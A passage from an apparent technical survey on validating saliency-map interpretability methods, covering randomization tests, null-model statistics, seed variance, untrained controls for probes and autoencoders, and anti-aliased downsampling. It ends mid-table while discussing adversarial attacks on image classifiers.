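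This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel. Suppose a channel has activations (1, 2, 3, 4) and the gradient is (2, 2, 0, 0), so the last two positions have no effect on the score. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 2, 3, 4), which is highest at one of those two positions. HiResCAM multiplies the activation and gradient at each position and gives (2, 4, 0, 0).

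The researchers tested several related methods on two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unused part. The first set combined photographs and the second consisted of generated images. The table gives the norm of the map in the unused part as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. (The norm is the square root of the sum of squares.)

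| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A uniform map would score 49%, so most of the methods favoured the visible part. But any score above zero is an error, because the unused part cannot affect the output.

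Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem exists before training. In a simple network with more than 20 random filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including the part the network does not use. Positive and negative channel weights are equally likely, but Grad-CAM keeps only positive totals, so the average is above zero. New random weights change which positions are highlighted, so the map passes the randomization test even though some of its highlights are false.

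### When to reject a method

Researchers still use the test to support new methods. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) introduced a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from image patches, which also form its saliency map. When they randomized it from the top, the absolute rank and Pearson correlations fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They took this low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

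The result supports the weaker conclusion that the map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM would meet the same standard. The better evidence for the new map is that, by construction, its contributions add up to the class score. The remaining correlation is hard to interpret without a baseline. Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, so even maps for unrelated images may be somewhat similar.

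The strongest reason to reject a method is that its map stays the same after every layer has been given new weights and the outputs have changed. Two maps should count as the same if they are about as similar as the maps the original network produces before and after an imperceptible change to the image. The structure they share should also change with the photograph, so that a fixed grid cannot explain the similarity. If the map also stays the same on a task with two objects, where the trained network should use only one of them, the method is unsuitable for claims about what that network learned.

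If randomizing only the final layer's weights changes the class scores but not the map, and the maps for different classes are also nearly identical, then the map cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. It may still show which features the early layers detect.

Moderate similarity after top-down randomization does not justify rejecting a method, nor does a lower similarity score justify preferring one method over another. Passing the test is also not enough reason to trust a map, since a map of pure noise would pass.

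## Testing a finding against many comparison networks

The weight randomization test checks whether a method's maps depend on the network's weights. Researchers often have a narrower question, such as whether a classifier's gradient is concentrated on the animal in the picture because of what the network learned. A method can pass the test even if a particular finding made with it comes from the network's architecture.

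To test a finding, the researcher expresses it as a score and computes that score for the trained network and a set of null models. Null models are comparison networks that have the same architecture but lack the learned mechanism under study. If they score as high as the trained network, the finding is not evidence of that mechanism.

### Choosing the comparison networks

| Comparison network | What it keeps | Question it answers |
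|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | Architecture and initialization scheme | Does the finding require training? |
| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | Architecture and the exact distribution of each layer's weights | Does it require the learned arrangement of the weights, or only their sizes? |
| One block reinitialized | The trained weights everywhere else | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
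| Network trained on permuted labels | Architecture, images and training procedure | Does it require a real relationship between images and labels? |
| Early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | Initial weights and the first part of training | Had it appeared by then? |
| Fully trained network from another seed | Architecture, data and training procedure | Does it recur when only the randomness changes? |

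A network trained from another random seed has probably learned the mechanism too, so it cannot serve as a null model for testing whether training produced the finding. It is useful for checking whether the finding is specific to one training run.

Fresh random weights are the simplest choice, but they differ from trained weights in many ways at once. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) separated these differences by copying one property at a time from a trained layer to a random one. They measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output. A layer's weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions that the layer connects and Σ contains the strength of each connection. Giving a random layer the trained directions improved reconstruction in 11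 of 13 models, while giving it the trained strengths tended to worsen it. Training can therefore have effects that partly cancel, so a small gap between trained and random networks does not mean that training changed little.

Shuffling the trained weights removes one of these differences, because the weights keep their sizes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses a related shuffle in language models, which destroys the model's behaviour but largely preserves the average size of the activations in each layer. In a convolutional network, shuffling individual weights across a layer destroys the smooth shapes of trained kernels, so it changes the texture of the gradient. Shuffling whole kernels, so that each one connects a different pair of channels, keeps their shapes. A finding that survives shuffling whole kernels but not shuffling individual weights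 depends more on the kernels' shapes than on how the network combines its channels.

Reinitializing a block also disrupts the trained layers after it, because they receive activations unlike any in training. A change in the finding therefore shows that the finding depends on the block's trained weights, but not that the mechanism is in that block.

Networks trained on permuted labels, such as those of Adebayo and colleagues, may still learn to detect edges, so they are a stricter comparison than random networks for a claim about classes. Early checkpoints also reflect some learning. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020), networks that resumed training from the weights reached after 500 or 2,000 steps did better than networks trained from the original initialization, but not when the researchers first shuffled those weights within layers. The arrangement of the weights therefore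 already mattered at that stage.

The choice of null model can determine the result. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which tests 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data, describes this choice as one of the study's most consequential decisions. Its strictest rule requires a finding's score to exceed the 95th percentile of scores from every kind of null model. The rule would also suit gradient maps, as long as the comparison includes only networks that lack the claimed mechanism. If it included other fully trained networks, the rule would reject findings that training reliably produces.

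Random noise is too weak a comparison. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, maps from a completely randomized ResNet34 had slightly better deletion scores than maps of Gaussian noise. A trained network's map could therefore beat noise for reasons unrelated to training.

A single null network is not enough, because random networks can differ greatly. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the internal representations of small networks as geometric complexes and counts their pieces. For one architecture and one set of inputs, three untrained networks gave counts between 8 and 419. If the trained network had been compared with only one of them, the conclusion could have been reversed by the choice of network.

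### How much maps vary between training runs

Woerl and colleagues measured how much saliency maps vary between fully trained networks from different seeds. For each image they computed

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where μ is the average map over all the networks, σ is the standard deviation at each pixel, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. If two pixels have averages of 3 and 0 and standard deviations of 4 and 3, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3/5, or 0.6.

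They trained 30 networks for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, with images 128 pixels wide. The average ratio for plain gradients was between 0.44 and 0.59 in all six cases. The table gives the Imagenette results for several methods. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it. The SmoothGrad results come from applying noise averaging to Integrated Gradients.

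| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

A ratio of 0.59 means two networks' maps of the same image have little in common. If the noise is independent between networks, the expected cosine similarity between two maps is about SNR²/(1 + SNR²), or 0.26. The true ratios are probably slightly lower than the measured ones, because the average of 30 maps still contains some noise. If the networks shared no signal, the measured ratio would still be about 1/√30, or 0.18.

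Grad-CAM's high ratios are harder to interpret. At this resolution, the last layer of a ResNet18 is 4 × 4, so each map contains only 16 separate values. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so even unrelated maps share a positive average. If the values before this step were normally distributed with mean zero, unrelated maps would have a ratio of about 0.68. Taking absolute values instead would give 1.32. Grad-CAM's ratios on Imagenette are well above 0.68, so its maps do seem to agree more than gradients do, but the raw ratios exaggerate the difference.

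*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports a similar problem with SSIM. Grad-CAM maps from separately trained networks had high SSIM scores because of their concentrated, block-like patterns, but their most important pixels overlapped only modestly. Smoothing gradient maps also made them more similar across networks. Agreement between networks can therefore come from the coarseness of the maps as well as from what the networks learned.

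When Woerl and colleagues fixed the initial weights, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but about 70% of the variance relative to the signal remained. Some of the added signal may also be specific to those initial weights, since structure that comes from them now appears in every network.

The training procedure also affects the ratio, which for ResNet18 on Imagenette was 0.79 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 0.59 with the faster procedure in the main experiment. The researchers consider these values similar, and both are below 1, but the difference is larger than the one from fixing the initial weights. Replacing batch normalization with another normalization method barely changed the ratio (0.694 and 0.702).

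To study the effect of architecture, the researchers trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, using designs with one to four layers and 4 to 128 filters, and 20 networks for each design. The ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of filters, as expected from averaging over more paths, and fell as the number of layers increased. Adding ReLU or max pooling caused the largest drop, which fits the finding that gradients shatter in deep ReLU networks.

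A smooth activation function alone does not seem to solve the problem. The VGG19 networks for Imagenette used softplus instead of ReLU, and their ratio was still only 0.59. The ReLU version had a ratio of 0.44, but on CIFAR-10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function. The most stable designs in the Fashion-MNIST experiment were linear ones whose training problem is convex, so it has no separate local minima. The researchers suggest that nonlinear networks either amplify small numerical differences or settle into different local minima.

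### What averaging over networks keeps

Averaging the maps of n independently trained networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. With 30 networks, a ratio of 0.59 becomes about 3.2, and the cosine similarity between two such averages would be about 0.91. Even SHAP's ratio on ResNet101 would rise to 1.8. When Woerl and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 networks at each optimization step of feature visualization, the images were often cleaner and showed more complete features of the class.

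But averaging keeps any pattern that all the networks share, and how visible an architectural artifact is depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. In the earlier example of a layer with three random weights and a stride of 2, every other pixel has twice the gradient variance of its neighbours. If the researcher averages signed maps from many untrained networks, every pixel approaches zero and the grid fades with the noise. If the researcher takes absolute values first, the averages for the two sets of pixels approach 0.80 and 1.13 times the standard deviation of the weights (assuming normally distributed weights and an incoming gradient of 1), and the grid becomes clearer as more networks are added. Pixels with no connection to the output remain at zero in both cases.

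Averaging the maps of an equal number of untrained networks, processed in the same way, would show which parts of the pattern appear without training. This comparison also helps interpret high signal-to-noise ratios, since part of the "signal" may be a pattern that any network with those layers would have.

Averaging across networks also changes the question being studied. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the details of each network as noise. That suits a researcher studying a disease, but not a doctor who needs to understand one particular classifier.

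### Calculating a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with null models into a hypothesis test. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, running an interpretability method on a random network shows whether the method produces explanations where there is nothing to explain.

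The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures the finding, computes it for the trained network, and then computes it in exactly the same way for B null networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1).

The extra 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the statistic, the trained network would be equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all B + 1 networks, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1).

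Suppose the finding is that a classifier's gradient concentrates on the main object in a photograph. The statistic could be the share of squared gradient inside the object's bounding box, averaged over 500 images. The trained network scores 0.71, and 19 untrained networks score between 0.57 and 0.63. None of them reaches 0.71, so p = (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. If one untrained network had scored 0.72, p would be (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10.

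With 19 null networks, p cannot go below 0.05 however large the effect is. A trained network with a score of 0.95 would have the same p-value as one with 0.71, so the researcher should also report the size of the difference. The minimum p-value is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. Using more images does not lower this limit, because the test compares networks.

Testing many statistics makes false positives more likely, as the salmon study illustrated. If training has no effect, a researcher who tests 12 layers separately at the 0.05 level will get an average of 0.6 false positives. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0042 and requires at least 239 null networks. A method that needs fewer networks is to record the highest score over all 12 layers in every network, trained or not, and test only that number. If the layers'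 scores have different scales, the researcher needs to standardize them first.

This test concerns one trained network. Showing that a training procedure reliably produces the finding also requires several trained networks. If the scores of four trained and four untrained networks do not overlap, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 2/70, or 0.029, because only two of the 70 ways to divide eight scores between the two groups put the four highest scores in the same group. This p-value is smaller than one trained network and 19 untrained ones can give, but it requires more training.

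### Using other training runs as the comparison

Researchers sometimes want to know whether a change in training affected a network, for example whether removing a pattern from the images removed it from the maps. The effect would have to be larger than the difference between two ordinary training runs, so random networks are the wrong comparison.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, tested such a claim for a language model they had retrained on a new task. They recorded which internal features were active together before and after retraining. The original and retrained models were 0.057 to 0.062 apart, but two retrained models that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Someone who compared only one retrained model with the original could have attributed the whole distance to the new task.

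They also proved that with k retrained models, the smallest p-value the comparison can guarantee is 1/(k + 1), even though there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of models to measure. Four retrained models give six pairs, but the limit is still 1/5, because the pairs are not independent and, if the original model were just another run, any of the five models could have been the odd one out. The test can also miss real effects, because a distance within the usual variation does not rule out a change that all the runs share.

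Networks whose saliency maps are compared should also make the same predictions. Otherwise, two maps may differ simply because they explain different answers. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) trained 200 text classifiers with different seeds. It kept only the classifiers whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only the texts that all of these classifiers labelled alike.

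### Results of the test for probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test to linear probes, simple models that predict a property from a network's activations. Researchers often take a probe's success as evidence that the network has learned the property. Each of the three experiments used 100 null networks.

The first experiment used probes to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes clearly beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from randomly initialized ones at any layer, although the difference between them tended to grow in the later layers.

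The task in the second experiment was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers of BERT performed significantly better than random networks, and the effects were much smaller than those measured against a simple baseline. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the input word vectors and survives a series of random layers.

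The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, another language model. The null networks kept the trained word vectors and randomized the layers after them. The word vectors explained about 45% of the variance in location on their own and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. The difference is reliable, but it can still be small in absolute terms, because the null networks all use the same word vectors and their scores vary little.

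The third experiment also shows that the choice of null model changes what is being tested. A network with random word vectors would test whether any part of training contributed to the result, while keeping the trained vectors isolates the contribution of the later layers. Similarly, for a saliency map, one could keep the trained early layers of an image classifier and randomize the rest to test whether a pattern requires more than the features those early layers detect.

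### Why beating random weights proves little

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting these false positives "a low bar". Rejecting the random networks as an explanation shows that training affected the statistic, but many different changes during training could have had that effect.

In the bounding-box example, the trained network scored 0.71 and the untrained ones about 0.60, but this difference doesn't show that the trained network learned to recognize the objects. Training also produces kernels that respond to edges, and objects in photographs may have more edges than their backgrounds. A network that detected edges without recognizing the objects could therefore also outscore all 19 random networks. Adding another thousand random networks would make the p-value smaller without ruling out this explanation.

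A better null model would keep the edge detectors and remove only what the network learned about the classes. The researcher could reinitialize the later blocks or train a network on permuted labels. The researcher could also change the statistic. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, they could measure how much of the gradient moves from one animal to the other when the explained score changes from "dog" to "cat". An edge detector alone would not produce this shift.

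Even a strict null model cannot show that only one mechanism fits the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes false positives from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the measurements equally well. Two networks could both shift their gradient from the dog to the cat, one because it recognizes ears and the other because it recognizes fur. Telling them apart would require another experiment, such as editing the ears and fur separately.

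### Untrained controls for other methods

The same problem affects methods that do not use gradients. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers often evaluate these features automatically. One language model describes what seems to activate a feature, and a model then uses the description to predict where in a text the feature will be active.

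In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was larger for the smallest models. On most measures, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the original initial weights did. Part of the difference between a trained network and a freshly initialized one can therefore come from the size of the weights alone.

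Heap and colleagues did separate the trained model from the random ones with a different statistic, entropy, which measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy increased in the later layers of the trained model but not in the random models, where features tended to respond to one or a few words. The autoencoders therefore found something that depended on training, which the usual scores did not detect.

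In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at their random starting values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A high score needs to pass both controls, because this one concerns what the autoencoder learned, while the random language models test whether the features depend on what the language model learned.

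Probes of a network that designs drug molecules gave an even closer match. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) used the network's activations to predict how drug-like a molecule is. The probe explained 0.586 of the variance for the trained network and 0.581 for an untrained one. The researchers tested only one untrained network, but the scores for the ten other properties were also close. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed it in ways the probes did not detect.

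Pretraining can lower a network's score. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity with random ones, using a score where 0.5 is chance. In one evaluation, the pretrained networks scored about 0.57 and the random ones about 0.67. In another, the pretrained network led by 19 percentage points. A control on one task therefore cannot replace a control on another.

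Some findings do disappear in untrained networks. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for concepts such as animals or emotions in the signs of individual activations in language models. They detected nearly all of 175 concepts in the trained models, but only 0, 0 and 11 in randomly initialized versions of three of these models. With one random network per model (B = 1), a formal test could not give a p-value below 0.5, but the difference is so large that a few more random networks would probably not close it.

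Another pattern in the same study did not require training. When the researchers plotted all the activations across the layers, they saw a lattice that expanded with depth and looked much the same for every input. The lattice also appeared in the untrained random networks. Training changed only its internal structure, making it less symmetric and less even. Both patterns came from the same models, and comparing those models with the untrained networks showed that one pattern depended on training and the other mostly did not.

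## Changing the downsampling and retraining

Untrained networks can show that a grid pattern appears without training, but they have the same layers as the trained network, so they don't show which layer causes it. A researcher who suspects the downsampling can replace it with layers that suppress aliasing, train the new network and measure its gradient. If the grid remains, the replaced layers were probably not its main cause. If it disappears, the reason could be the new layers or the different weights that came from retraining.

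### Blur pooling

Max pooling with a stride of 2 combines two operations. It takes the maximum of a window at every position, and then it keeps every second result. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, put a blur between them:

1. Take the maximum at every position.
2. Blur the result with a fixed kernel, such as (1, 2, 1)/4.
3. Keep every second value.

Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which repeats beyond its ends. Taking the maximum of each two-pixel window gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Ordinary max pooling keeps every second value, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row moves by one pixel it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The blur changes the intermediate row to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. With the blur, the shift changes each output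 by 0.25, whereas without it the shift changes every second output by 1.

The blur also evens out the backward pass. Suppose the incoming gradient is 1 everywhere and the brightness rises steadily from left to right. In ordinary max pooling, the right-hand pixel of each window is brighter, so the gradient across the pixels is 0, 1, 0, 1. In blur pooling, every maximum receives a gradient of 1/2 and every pixel is the maximum of exactly one window, so the gradient is 1/2 everywhere.

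If the pixels alternate between dark and bright, each bright pixel is the maximum of two windows, and the gradient is 0, 1, 0, 1 even with blur pooling. But this pattern would move with the image. Blur pooling therefore removes the grid that stays in place, but not the speckle that comes from selecting a maximum.

To apply blur pooling to a strided convolution, the network computes the convolution and ReLU at every position, then blurs and subsamples the result. The 2 × 2 kernel in *Smooth Deep Saliency* has a gradient that repeats 1, 1, 1, −1. With blur pooling, every pixel would have a gradient of 0.5, as long as all the ReLUs are active.

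Zhang trained nine ImageNet classifiers with blurs of three different widths, and accuracy rose in every case. The widest blur, (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16, raised the accuracy of a ResNet50 from 76.16% to 77.04%. It also raised the network's consistency, which is how often two randomly shifted copies of an image receive the same label, from 89.20% to 91.31%. On CIFAR-10, when the training images included random shifts, the widest blur raised the consistency of a VGG network from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered its accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%.

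The benefit may be smaller for unusual images. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested anti-aliased networks with their own procedures and found a relatively small effect. For images unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the predicted class.

Zhang also trained the blur kernels instead of keeping them fixed. Accuracy stayed about the same, but with the five-value kernel, consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training started from a good anti-aliasing filter and moved away from it, which supports the earlier argument that the usual objective does not reward anti-aliasing.

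To save computation, Zhang left the first strided convolution of the anti-aliased ResNets unchanged. That layer is the closest to the input, so few layers can weaken the grid it produces in a gradient map. A faint grid with a period of two pixels in one of these networks' gradient maps is therefore not evidence against aliasing as the cause.

### Cutting frequencies in the Fourier domain

A blur weakens the frequencies that cause aliasing but does not remove all of them. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) makes this objection to blur pooling and proposes a layer that works on frequencies directly. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple version of this idea. Its layer, FLC pooling, computes the Fourier transform of each channel, keeps only the frequencies below half the maximum in each direction, and transforms the result back into a map with half the width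 and height. From a 32 × 32 map, it keeps a 16 × 16 block of coefficients.

In the backward pass, the layer replaces the coefficients it discarded with zeros. The gradient leaving the layer therefore has no energy above half the highest frequency in either spatial direction. ReLUs and convolutions closer to the input can add high frequencies again.

The sharp cut causes an artifact of its own. Keeping a block of frequencies and discarding the rest is equivalent to convolving the map with the function

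sin(πm/2) / (πm/2),

where m is the distance in positions. At distances from 0 to 5, its values are 1, 0.64, 0, −0.21, 0 and 0.13. A bright point therefore acquires ripples of alternating sign, an effect called ringing. A gradient that arrives at a single output position spreads back in the same shape. FLC pooling thus replaces a grid across the whole map with ripples around the strongest gradients, which repeat every four positions and fade with distance.

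Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, noticed such ripples around the head of a zebra in a downsampled photograph. Their successor to FLC pooling, called ASAP, multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window before the cut:

H(n) = α − (1 − α) cos(2πn/N), with α = 25/46.

Here N is the width of the spectrum and n runs from 0 to N, with the lowest frequency in the middle. The window equals 1 at the lowest frequency and falls to 0.09 at the highest.

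The researchers report that the ringing disappeared in their examples. But if the window spans the whole spectrum, as the formula suggests, it still equals 0.54 at the cut, leaving a smaller jump. The ripple at a distance of three positions shrinks from 21% to 14% of the central value. ASAP should therefore produce weaker ringing in a gradient map than FLC pooling does, but not eliminate it.

The two layers also performed almost equally well on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 40.80% with standard downsampling, 50.51% with FLC pooling and 50.76% with ASAP. The researchers downloaded the weights for the standard network instead of training it themselves, so differences in training may explain some of the ten-point gain. They trained only one network with each of the new layers, so the difference between FLC pooling and ASAP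 is too small to interpret.

### Why accuracy improves

*An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues, 2020) tests where a blur helps by adding one to a single type of layer in a ResNet-50 and training the network on ImageNet. The standard network was 76.49% accurate. The table shows results for a blur three positions wide, averaged over three random seeds.

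| Layers with a blur | Blur after the layer | Blur and larger receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 76.10% | 75.27% |
| Max pooling | 76.56% | 74.88% |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88% | 76.64% |
| Strided skip connections | 77.15% | Not tested |
| All convolutions | 73.91% | 73.06% |

Adding a fixed blur helped most in the skip connections, whose 1 × 1 kernels cannot learn to blur. It reduced accuracy in the first convolution, where the 7 × 7 kernels can already learn to do so. This pattern fits the aliasing explanation.

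The last column is a control. A blur enlarges a layer's receptive field, the region that can influence each output, which might improve accuracy by itself. To test this, the researchers blurred and subsampled the map before the convolution instead of after it, so that the trained kernel covered a larger region. Accuracy fell below the standard network's for the first convolution and max pooling, but stayed slightly above it for the main path.

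This control does not cover the skip connections, where the gain is largest. A 1 × 1 kernel uses a single position whether it comes before or after the subsampling, so the reordering would not change these layers. Besides preventing aliasing, the blur lets every position contribute to a skip connection's output, while subsampling alone discards three of every four. The gain could come from that extra information. The control networks also all include a blur, so none of them tests the effect of a larger receptive field alone.

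*Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (Park and Kim, 2021) rejects the aliasing explanation. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which cancels some of their errors. Park and Kim argue that averaging neighbouring positions in a feature map has a similar effect. Their layer limits the size of the activations and then averages each 2 × 2 window, just before the network downsamples. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 76.9%, about as much as Zhang's blur.

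Their main evidence comes from a version of VGG-16 with no activation function directly before the blur. Blurring alone worsened this network's predictions on CIFAR-100, even though it still removed high frequencies. When the researchers limited the activations before blurring, the predictions improved. They also question Zhang's suggestion that blurring acts as regularization, which improves a network by keeping it from fitting the training data too closely. In a ResNet-18 trained with dropout, their layer reduced the training loss from 0.0220 to 0.0194, so the network fitted the training data better.

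The VGG-16 result shows that reducing aliasing is not enough to improve predictions. Aliasing could still be harmful, because a blur also removes useful detail, and in that network the loss may have outweighed the benefit. Either way, better accuracy is not evidence that aliasing caused a grid in the gradient. The layer's arithmetic determines how a blur affects the grid, regardless of why accuracy improves.

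### Studies of saliency maps

Most of this research measures accuracy and robustness, not saliency maps. The chest X-ray study by Arya and colleagues is an exception. The grids in its saliency maps disappeared when the networks filtered out high frequencies before downsampling.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also examines the maps directly, comparing networks trained on ordinary images, networks trained on adversarial images, and adversarially trained networks with a Gaussian blur applied to their feature maps. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under small changes to the image, but it could make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. The blur restored stability, and the saliency maps remained concentrated.

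These results suggest that smoothing inside a network can improve its saliency maps. The comparison uses the blur only with adversarial training, so it does not show what the blur would do in an ordinarily trained network. It also does not show how much of the improvement comes directly from the blur and how much from the different weights the network learns with it.

### Separating the layers from the weights

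Networks trained with and without blur pooling can have considerably different weights. Zhang found that VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 with blur pooling learned smoother kernels throughout, and that wider blurs led to smoother kernels. Smooth kernels also reduce the high frequencies in the gradient, so an anti-aliased network could have a cleaner gradient map because of the blur, its learned kernels, or both.

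Comparing trained networks of both architectures with copies kept at their starting weights gives a two-by-two design that helps separate these effects. The numbers below are invented, and each represents an average over five networks and many images. The first score is the share of the gradient's energy above half the highest frequency, and the second is the share of the squared gradient inside a box around the main object.

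| Network | High-frequency energy | Gradient inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard | 60% | 50% |
| Untrained, anti-aliased | 40% | 50% |
| Trained, standard | 55% | 70% |
| Trained, anti-aliased | 20% | 69% |

Before training, the standard networks have 20 points more high-frequency energy than the anti-aliased ones. This difference is an effect of the architecture, since the data cannot explain it. Training reduces the energy by 5 points in the standard networks and by 20 points in the anti-aliased ones, which widens the difference to 35 points. Training therefore changes the effect of the architecture by 35 − 20 = 15 points, which is the interaction. Someone who compared only the trained networks might attribute all 35 points to the arithmetic of the layers.

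An interaction does not prove that the blur changed what the networks learned, since the same blur may affect trained weights more than random ones. A fifth set of networks can help distinguish these possibilities by combining the trained weights of the standard networks with the anti-aliased layers, without further training. If these networks have 30% high-frequency energy, changing the layers alone accounts for 25 of the 35 points and the different weights for the other 10. Muzellec and colleagues probably made such a swap with average pooling. As in their case, the modified networks may classify poorly, so the researcher should check their accuracy.

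The second score leads to a different conclusion. Training raises the share of the gradient inside the box by 20 points in the standard networks and by 19 in the anti-aliased ones, and the architecture makes almost no difference. The concentration on the object therefore depends on training and does not need the original downsampling. If the trained anti-aliased networks had scored 55%, most of the concentration would have required both training and the original layers. This could happen if, for example, the standard networks recognized the object by a fine texture that the blur removes. The concentration would then be structure that only some architectures learn.

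Whether anti-aliasing and training interact also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If anti-aliasing reduces a score from 60% to 30% before training and from 40% to 20% afterwards, its effect shrinks from 30 to 20 percentage points, but it halves the score both times. The researcher should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

Measuring an interaction takes more networks than measuring a simple difference, because all four averages contribute uncertainty. Suppose the scores of individual networks have a standard deviation of 4 points and vary independently. With one network in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is 8 points, so an interaction of 15 could plausibly be due to chance. With five in each cell, the standard error is 3.6 points, and 15 would be strong evidence of an interaction. A fixed blur has no trainable weights,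 so a standard network and an anti-aliased one can start from the same initial weights. This removes one source of variation, but Woerl and colleagues found that maps still varied greatly between networks with the same initial weights.

### Aliasing and adversarial perturbations

A grid in the gradient can reveal a real weakness in the network. If a layer averages three pixels with a stride of 2, the gradient of its summed output alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Brightening every pixel with the larger gradient by one step and darkening the others by one step raises the sum by a third of a step per pair of pixels, or about 37 steps across a row of 224 pixels. With the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4, the gradient is the same at every pixel and the changes cancel. Photographs contain little detail this fine, so good accuracy on photographs does not rule out the weakness.

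The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a common way to attack a classifier, chooses its perturbation in a similar way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the training loss and ε is the largest change allowed at any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps.

*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) tests whether aliasing helps adversarial attacks succeed. It illustrates the idea with a simple system that detects horizontal changes in brightness and then keeps every second position. An attacker can change the pixels that affect the positions it keeps and use the other pixels to make the perturbation less visible.

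The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks, with ε in brightness steps of an 8-bit image.

| Network | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
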